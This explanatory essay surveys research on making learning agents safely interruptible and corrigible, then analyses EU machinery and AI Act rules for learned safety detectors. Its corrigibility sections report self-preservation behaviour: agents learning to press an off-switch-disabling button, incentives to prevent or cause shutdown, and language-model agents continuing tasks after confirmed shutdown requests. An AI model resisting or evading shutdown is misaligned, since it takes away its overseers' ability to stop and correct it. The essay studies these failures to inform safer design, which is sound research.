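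*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains on an outdoor trip, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is not an easy fix, because it is likely to introduce another bias.

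Automatic stops could have the same effect, and could also hide a detector's faults. Suppose a reflective rack makes the person detector open the relay on half of the robot's trips down one aisle. If the robot learns from its stops, it will begin to avoid that aisle, and the false alarms will disappear from the log even though nobody has fixed the detector. If the detector misses people in another aisle, the robot will stop there less often and may come to prefer it.

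### A definition of safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat a stop as a temporary change of policy, not as an event in the robot's surroundings. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let π(a | h) be the probability that the agent's own policy chooses action a. During an interruption the agent follows another policy, π_INT, which might simply hold still. The policy it actually follows is

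INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ·I(h)·π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ·I(h))·π(a | h).

I(h) is 1 if the robot should be interrupted given the history h, for example because someone has pressed the button, and 0 if it shouldn't. It can also be a probability in between. θₜ is the maximum probability that the interruption takes effect at step t. If I(h) is 1 and θₜ is 0.9, the robot holds still with probability 0.9 and otherwise follows its own policy.

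Now let V*(hₜ) be the reward that the best possible policy would collect from step t onwards, and V^π(hₜ) the reward that the agent's own policy would collect, both calculated as if nobody will ever interrupt again. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, there is a sequence θₜ that rises to 1 such that

V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞.

The history hₜ includes all the interruptions so far. However often people have stopped the agent, the gap in quality between its decisions and those of an agent that expects no more stops shrinks to zero in the long run. A weaker version only requires the average of this gap to shrink to zero.

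This is weaker than strict non-interference, since it allows stops to change the agent's decisions for any finite time. It also means that the warehouse robot keeps going out in the rain and someone has to keep fetching it. Orseau and Armstrong can accept this because they assume the designers have already specified the right rewards. If a supervisor stops a safely interruptible robot because an aisle is dangerous, the robot doesn't learn from the stop to keep away, so someone has to change the rewards or close the aisle.

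This problem arises only with agents that people have to interrupt during learning. If a robot has finished learning, engineers can freeze its policy's weights and then add the stop.

### A route worth 10, and an alternative worth 6

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward after taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves one entry towards a new target:

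Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, α sets how far each update moves the entry, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the highest value among the actions available in s′, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes there.

Suppose a route leads to a state where continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, and a supervisor forces the robot to stop there half the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, let r be 0, γ be 1 and α be 0.1, and let both estimates for the route start at 10.

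After a stop, Q-learning computes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10, because continuing is still the best action in the next state, whatever the robot did there. Sarsa computes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If the robot completes the next trip, Sarsa's estimate rises to 9.1, and the next stop lowers it to 8.19. If stops and completed trips keep alternating, the estimate falls below 6 at the seventh stop and eventually fluctuates around 5.

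If the robot also has an alternative route worth 6 on which nobody stops it, the Q-learning robot stays with the original route and the Sarsa robot switches. The switch is justified, since the original route brings in only 5 on average. But the Sarsa robot now avoids the original route because people stop it there, which is the behavior the designers wanted to prevent.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with one change. Their version, Safe Sarsa, updates the table using a next action a′ drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption. After a stop, that policy would nearly always have chosen to continue, so the update nearly always uses 10.

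| Algorithm | Value used after a completed trip | Value used after a stop | Long-run estimate | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 10 | 10 | Original |
| Sarsa | 10 | 0 | 5 on average | Alternative |
| Safe Sarsa | 10 | 10 | 10 | Original |

The Safe Sarsa row leaves out exploration. While the robot still tries random actions, its own policy sometimes stops it, which lowers the estimate a little until the exploration fades.

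Q-learning keeps its estimate of 10 only if the software records the forced action as "stop". If the software records the "continue" that the robot proposed, continuing will appear to lead to 10 half the time and 0 the other half. The estimated value of continuing then falls to 5, and Q-learning also avoids the route.

### What the theorems require

The theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and rewards within fixed limits. The learning rate α must shrink over time, but slowly enough that later experience still affects what the agent learns. The agent must keep trying every action in every state forever, while its own policy settles on the action with the highest value.

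Interruptions can limit this exploration. If the robot stops every time it reaches the door, it never finds out what lies outside. To prevent this, θₜ lets the agent ignore some stop signals early on and fewer as time passes. One schedule that satisfies the theorems is θₜ = 1 − c/log t, where 0 < c ≤ 1.

That schedule is slow. With c = 1, an agent still ignores about 7% of stop signals after a million steps, or roughly 28 hours at ten decisions a second. Setting c to 0.1 cuts this to 0.7%. Neither rate is acceptable for an emergency stop, which ISO's standard requires to work at all times. Orseau and Armstrong do not settle whether the probability of obeying a stop could rise faster. In practice the conflict may often be avoidable. If people stop the robot on only half its visits to a state, it has plenty of chances to explore there even if every stop works. The proof requires unreliable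 stops only in states where the robot would otherwise be stopped on every visit.

Some writers on AI risk had argued that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because being shut down lowers its expected reward. As a counterexample, Orseau and Armstrong prove the weak version of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent. The proof shows that an agent can in principle learn very well and still tolerate interruptions, but it doesn't show how the agents that companies build will behave.

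The paper also leaves out scheduled stops. If a robot shuts down every night at 2 a.m., its owner wants it to put down the box it is carrying first, but an agent that acts as if no stop will ever come has no reason to prepare. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper, extends the definition to several agents learning at once.

Q-learning is called off-policy because it can learn about the best policy while following a different one, whereas Sarsa is on-policy. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) finds that this distinction doesn't determine which algorithms are safe to interrupt. One way of extending Sarsa to interrupted actions behaves like Q-learning, although it is on-policy. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), another version ignores an interruption's effect on the current action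 but accounts for its effect on later ones, and so tries to disable the off-switch. Engineers therefore have to check which action the update uses.

### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017), turns the problem into a small test in a simulated warehouse laid out as a grid. The agent's route to the goal runs through a narrow corridor with an interruption tile. Half the time, this tile holds the agent in place until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but stepping on it makes the route longer.

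The agent gains 50 points at the goal and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Going straight to the goal takes 8 steps and scores 42 if the agent isn't interrupted, while going by way of the button takes 12 steps and scores 38. An interrupted episode scores about −100, so the direct route averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29, and an agent that only maximises its reward will use the button.

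Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that ignores the button, so they also gave each agent a hidden performance score, equal to its reward in uninterrupted episodes. The direct route scores higher, 42 to 38. They call the score an imperfect stand-in for safe interruptibility because it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms that use neural networks in place of a table: A2C, which is on-policy, and Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning. They trained each for a million steps from 20 different random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. A2C learned to use the button and Rainbow did not, as the theory predicts. The recording problem came up here too, because Rainbow's result depended on updating with the action that the interruption forced (up), not the one the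 agent had proposed (left). They had to change their code to do this.

This was a useful check that the theory holds for neural networks, but it used only one tiny map and one algorithm of each kind. The discarded runs also make it hard to say how dependable either result was.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the same grid to language models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. When it walked onto the tile and the episode stopped, it concluded that it had picked the item up. An agent can therefore score well on this test without knowing there is an off-switch.

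Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the route over the button when it got no safety feedback. When it got a bare warning each time it stepped on the button, it wrote itself a rule against doing so within a few episodes. This approach is quick and easy to inspect, but it is a different kind of solution because the model learns to avoid one particular button while the incentive to use it remains.

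### Utility indifference

An agent that plans ahead can also have reasons to interfere with a stop it has never experienced, if it can predict that someone may press the button. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. The threat alone doesn't make the AI behave, because it also gives the AI a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the detonation happens.

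Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analyse this idea with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, scores the agent's normal work, and another, U_S, rewards it for shutting down properly. The obvious design uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does.

With that design, a great deal depends on how much shutdown is worth. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can give up 1 point of its work to lower that chance to 10% or to raise it to 90%. Its expected scores are:

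| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Pay to make a press less likely | Pay to make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Adjusted for indifference | 10.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

If shutdown is worth too little, the agent pays to avoid it, and if it is worth too much, the agent pays to bring it about. A fixed value of 10 would work in this example, but only until the robot got a better or a worse job. The adjustment in the last row avoids this by adding a term to U_S that depends on the action the agent takes:

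f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

E stands for expected value. If the agent leaves the button alone, f is 10 − 4 = 6, so shutdown is worth 4 + 6 = 10, the same as carrying on. If it gives up 1 point to influence whether someone presses the button, both outcomes are worth 9. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any of its normal utility just to change the chance of a press. Until someone presses the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and believes nobody ever will. Safe interruptibility is much the same requirement for a learning agent.

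### No reason to keep the button working

An agent that plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes new software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could make the machinery obey the shutdown command, but it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to do so.

Suppose connecting a new conveyor to the stop lowers the value of normal work from 10 to 9.9. If the agent leaves it unconnected and someone presses the button, the conveyor keeps running, an outcome worth −1,000 under U_S. But f makes shutdown worth as much to the agent as normal work, which is 9.9 with the conveyor connected and 10 without. In the unconnected case, f grows to 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010. The agent therefore leaves the conveyor unconnected, because f fully offsets the loss from a shutdown, however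 disastrous. *Utility indifference*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, treats the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility as suspicious from the start.

This objection matters for fault reports. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, and they expect such an agent to repair a broken shutdown button or at least tell the programmers it is broken. An indifferent robot that notices a loose wire in its stop circuit has no reason to spend a second reporting it. The same seems true of Orseau and Armstrong's agents, because they learn to act as if they will not be stopped again. Designers who use either method therefore need something else to check the stop circuit, such as a separate monitor.

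Soares and colleagues also show that the agent can still have an incentive to cause a shutdown. Suppose it earns 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected payoff is 5. But it could arrange for the button to be pressed whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the adjustment makes the shutdown case worth 10 too. The agent prefers this arrangement even though it doesn't change the odds of heads. For the same reason, it has an incentive to prevent presses that would follow good news. Soares and colleagues think a different treatment of hypothetical cases might solve this problem, but they regard the neglected button as harder to fix because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

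Shutdown is also difficult to define. An agent controlling cranes could endanger people nearby if it let go of everything at once, while one that first dismantles what it has built may need to keep running for days. Cruise's engineers faced a small version of this choice when deciding whether a car should stay still or pull over after a collision.

### Replies since 2015

Many of the replies give the agent some other reason to accept an off switch. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent is uncertain about what people want and treats their decision to switch it off as evidence. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 to the person. Acting at once is worth −5 on average, while letting the person decide is worth 5 if the person always decides correctly. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, which an indifferent agent lacks.

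*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this result weakens if the person is irrational or the agent overconfident. If the agent is 99% sure that the action is good and thinks the person errs one time in ten, acting has an expected value of 9.7 and deferring about 8.9. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the game assumes an agent that is already trying to maximise what a person wants, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Soares and colleagues raised the related worry in 2015 that an agent can be uncertain about its goal and still resist attempts to correct how it resolves that uncertainty.

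The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences. It has no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so it has no reason to give anything up to bring about either, and it needn't be uncertain about its goals. His earlier theorems explain why such an unusual design may be necessary. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), they show that agents meeting modest-looking conditions of rationality will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something they value to do so, and that useful traits such as patience can make this worse. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims more broadly that no single reward signal can meet all five of the requirements set by Soares and colleagues across a general class of problems.

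*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. *The Law of Stop* notes that Benavoli's proposal to rank shutdown above every task works only if the surroundings can cope with the change to a safe state. Other researchers propose building an agent whose main goal is to be shut down. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might misbehave to get someone to press the button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) replies that the danger is less serious than it looks, and that an agent able to reach its own button would press it.

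For a machine that reports its own faults, the most useful change may be to the requirements. The usual requirements forbid the agent to cause a shutdown or prevent one. Read literally, they could count an honest report of failing brakes as a violation, since the supervisor who reads it will probably press the stop button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe ought to be able to encourage people to stop it. Carey and Everitt go further. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, they require an agent to keep people well enough informed to ask for a shutdown when one would help.

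### Language models told to shut down

In tests from 2025 and 2026, language-model agents usually stopped when told to, but some models sometimes continued the task or interfered with the shutdown. How often this happened depended heavily on the model, the task and the wording. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports such interference in several leading models. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* attributes the interference to unclear instructions, because in its tests Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting once the prompt gave shutdown priority.

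Ambiguity probably explains much of the resistance, but not all of it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a way to check that a shutdown request came from their operator. Overall non-compliance was between 0.8% and 3.6% across three settings, and some agents kept working even after the check had confirmed the request, often saying that they wanted to finish the task. In the models of Soares and colleagues, wanting to finish the work is enough to make an agent behave this way, even without a drive for self-preservation.

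## The European Union's rules for machines with learned safety functions

European Union law requires a machine's emergency stop to work at all times. Some research designs for interruptible agents let an agent ignore a few stop signals while it learns, so a manufacturer couldn't sell a machine controlled by such an agent in the EU. The law also requires machines to keep certain safety records and to stop when some faults occur.

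*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machines such as robot arms, and the safety components sold for them, but excludes most road vehicles and aircraft. Annex I lists products that need a special assessment before sale, and Annex III sets out the safety requirements.

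Suppose a robot arm packs boxes at a bench that people also use. A neural network checks camera images of the area around the arm ten times a second. If the network outputs "person", the controller stops the arm. The manufacturer trained the network and froze its weights before selling the arm. Under the regulation, this detector performs a safety function because it serves to reduce a risk and its failure could increase that risk.

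### Records for the authorities

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires every control system to allow a log of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale, and of data about any "intervention". The log covers five years from each upload. If the arm's manufacturer sends out a new version of the network in March 2028, the log must show that upload until March 2033. The section doesn't define "intervention", but the word probably means the same as in section 1.1.9, which uses it for legitimate or illegitimate changes to software and to the hardware that gives access to it.

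A machine whose software performs a safety function must also record data on how it makes safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year. This duty applies only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. It may not apply to the arm, because the arm's network no longer changes.

Both records serve "exclusively" to demonstrate to a national authority, on its reasoned request, that the machine complies with Annex III. Neither has to affect what the arm does. A separate computer could store copies of the detector's inputs and outputs, as the monitor on the warehouse robot does.

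The Machinery Regulation doesn't specify how much data each decision needs. In 4,000 hours of work a year, the detector makes 144 million decisions. Storing the time, verdict and score for each one, at 20 bytes a decision, would take about 3 gigabytes. Adding a 100-kilobyte image each time would take about 14 terabytes. The smaller record might satisfy the authorities, but if the detector missed someone, the record would show only "clear" and a low score. Saving images only when the arm stops would take much less space, but would leave out the misses, because a missed person doesn't cause a stop.

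Section 1.2.1 doesn't require anyone to read these records unless an authority asks for them, though a manufacturer can presumably study its own data for other reasons, within privacy law. The one-year record may therefore be more useful after an accident than for preventing one.

### Faults that must stop the machine

Annex III requires action when protective equipment is faulty. Section 1.2.1 requires protective devices, which include person detectors, to "remain fully effective or give a stop command". Section 1.2.6 applies the same requirement to power cuts and lost network connections. Under section 1.4.3, the machine must stop its moving parts or be unable to start if a component of a protective device fails or is missing. Section 1.4.2.2 sets the same rule for interlocked gates.

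If the camera's cable comes loose, the arm therefore must not just log "camera disconnected" and carry on. A designer can easily meet this requirement by having the relay open whenever the camera's signal disappears.

The regulation is harder to apply to partial faults. Suppose a monitor reports that the camera lens is dirty. If the dirt makes the detector less reliable, the detector is no longer fully effective, so the arm has to stop. But most of the monitor's alarms could be false, like those of the detector in the earlier example, where only 8% were true. The regulation doesn't specify how strong the evidence of a fault must be before the machine has to stop.

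This uncertainty could discourage manufacturers from fitting monitors. If a monitor logs "lens dirty" and the arm then operates normally for an hour, the log entry might be evidence that the manufacturer broke the law. An arm without a monitor would leave no such evidence. Official guidance could reduce this problem by explaining when a suspected fault counts as a failure.

### The emergency stop

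Section 1.2.4.3 requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop. The exceptions are hand-held and hand-guided machines, and machines where an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. The rules for the device are detailed:

- It must work at all times and in every operating mode. Section 1.2.5 lets a selected mode override every other mode, but not the emergency stop.
- Nobody can engage it without triggering a stop command, and the command must last until someone deliberately releases the device.
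- Releasing it must not restart the machine. It only makes a restart possible.
- It must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Where necessary, it must also trigger protective movements or allow someone to trigger them.
- It must back up other safeguards and not replace them.

The rule about additional risks matters if the arm has pinned someone against the bench. Cutting the power might leave the person trapped, so the arm may need to release its grip or back away. The regulation allows such movements but leaves the manufacturer to work out when they are safe.

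The emergency stop is only a backup, so the manufacturer can't use it to make up for poor detection of people. Having a person watch the arm isn't an easy substitute either, because under Section 1.1.6 designers are to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which is what Uber's test operators had to do.

The rules for restarting are looser after the detector stops the arm. In automatic mode, a machine may restart by itself if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. The arm could stop when someone approaches and resume once they leave. But if the person crouches and the detector no longer registers them, the arm might start moving again while they are still beside it. Requiring someone to press a start button after every stop would reduce this risk but cause more interruptions.

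Annex III also forbids a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. This would probably rule out the warehouse robot that learns to prefer an aisle where its detector misses people.

### When the detector is confidently wrong

The table applies these requirements to the arm. The one-year record is required only if the network counts as self-evolving.

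| Event | Record under section 1.2.1 | Does the arm have to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer uploads a new network | Software version, for five years | No |
| The detector outputs "person" | Decision data, for one year | Yes |
| The camera fails | No specific record of the failure | Yes, and it must not start |
| Someone presses the emergency stop | No specific record of the press | Yes, until someone releases the button and restarts the arm |
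| The detector outputs "clear" with a person beside the arm | Decision data, for one year | Nothing triggers a stop |

In the last row, the detector might give a crouching person a score of 0.02. The camera, computer and relay are all working, and the network is calculating what it learned to calculate, so it is unclear whether any component has "failed" in the sense of section 1.4.3. Even if one has, the arm has no signal that could trigger the stop.

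Other requirements concern the result, whatever the cause. Section 1.4.3 also requires that people can't reach parts in motion, and under section 1.2.1, errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Read literally, these rules forbid any missed detection that lets someone reach the moving arm. No manufacturer could show that a learned detector never misses anyone. The general principles of Annex III allow for this by requiring the machine to come as close as possible to an objective that the state of the art makes unattainable. But the sections on control systems and protective devices give no acceptable miss rate, so the manufacturer has to justify one in its risk assessment.

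The manufacturer can also make a miss less dangerous. Section 1.1.2 sets an order of priority: first remove or minimise the hazard through design, then add protective measures, and finally warn users about the remaining risks. A lighter, slower arm would therefore come before a better detector. A warning in the manual that the detector may miss crouching people would come last, and wouldn't excuse the manufacturer from the first two steps.

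Physical guards would also make the arm less dependent on the detector. Section 1.3.8.2 allows protective devices instead of guards, but if people have to reach into the machine while it runs, guards must block the moving parts they don't need to reach. Experts disagree about how far other measures may replace guards. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, covers a French paper on the revision of ISO 12100, a general machine-safety standard. The draft standard would allow alternatives where guards aren't practical, which appears to conflict with the regulation. Some participants argued that physical guards shouldn't be the only acceptable solution. The group agreed that the draft needed work.

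### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

Part A of Annex I includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine, but the special assessment then covers only those systems. For everything in Part A, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation officially approved to assess products.

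Neither the regulation's definitions nor those in Annex III cover "self-evolving". The ordinary meaning suggests a system that keeps changing after sale, which would exclude a frozen network. Annex III requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which supports this reading. Annex II also lists "software ensuring safety functions" separately from self-evolving components, so a frozen network could belong in the more general category. If the legislators had meant to include every learned network, they could also have written "using machine learning" and left out "self-evolving".

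Excluding frozen networks fits the wording better, but including them seems closer to the purpose of Part A, which requires an independent assessment. Under Article 6, a product that poses a serious risk belongs in Part A if, for example, no harmonised standards cover it or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both can be true of a frozen detector, because freezing its weights doesn't reveal which people it will miss. Excluding frozen networks might also leave little in the category, since few manufacturers are likely to let a safety function keep learning at a customer's site.

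Regular updates make it less clear whether a machine's behaviour is self-evolving. A manufacturer might collect images from its customers' robot arms, retrain the network every month and upload the new weights. The network is frozen between updates, but the arm's behaviour changes over its life. "Partially self-evolving" might describe this arrangement, although people decide on each change.

The answer matters less if the manufacturer sells the detector separately. Part B of Annex I lists protective devices that detect people, whether or not they use machine learning. According to the European Commission, a manufacturer can assess a Part B product itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European standards that a manufacturer can follow to show that it complies. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in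 Europe, reported in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (August 2026) that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the regulation. For now, a frozen detector sold separately will therefore probably need assessment by a notified body, whichever reading is right.

A detector built into the arm could be treated differently. Part B covers machinery and related products, and the regulation defines a safety component as something a company sells independently. If the arm's manufacturer develops its own frozen detector and never sells it separately, the detector may fall outside both parts, and the manufacturer could then usually assess it without a notified body. That would be odd, because the same network would need an independent assessment if the manufacturer bought it from a supplier.

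The Commission hasn't yet settled the question. A group of experts is writing a guide to the regulation, with a subgroup for AI safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a news page from a company that sells machine-safety software, reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on the five-year log. The editors had not fully agreed on the draft about AI safety functions. The finished guide won't be binding, so a court could read the regulation differently.

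A certificate issued under the 2006 directive remains valid until it expires, but the product must still meet any new requirements that apply to it. The European Commission expects manufacturers to be able to get a supplementary certificate limited to AI safety, cybersecurity or both.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets broader requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Three of its articles, as adopted in 2024, bear directly on fault reports:

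- Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help to identify risky situations and to monitor the system after sale.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to notice anomalies, avoid relying too much on the system's output, override it, and halt the system in a safe state.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and as much resilience to errors and faults as possible. The manufacturer must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and can use redundancy, including backup plans, to make it more robust.

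These logs have a wider purpose than the Machinery Regulation's one-year record, because the manufacturer is supposed to use them to find problems. Article 19 requires the manufacturer to keep them for at least six months. None of the three articles would make the arm stop for a person its detector had missed, but stating the detector's accuracy would make it easier for a customer to ask how often it misses people, and in what positions.

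Originally, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation would both have applied in full to a high-risk detector in a machine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Articles 12, 14 and 15 of the AI Act no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect those articles and the AI Act's rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

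EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. It could, for example, require logs that help find missed people, or repeat the general wording of Article 12.

The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The provider determines that purpose, and the European Union excludes systems intended only for convenience, efficiency or automation. The same network could therefore be a safety component if it opens the arm's relay but not if it only writes a maintenance log. However, the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people, so a log-only monitor might still qualify if staff take the absence of logged faults as proof that the arm is safe.

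Whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving could also affect these requirements. As adopted in 2024, Article 6(1) of the AI Act classifies a safety component in a product as high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment. If the arm's built-in detector doesn't need one, the Commission's new requirements may not cover it. If the network doesn't count as self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation's one-year record doesn't apply either. The manufacturer would still have to log the detector's software versions and stop the arm if the camera failed, but might not have to record the detector's decisions.
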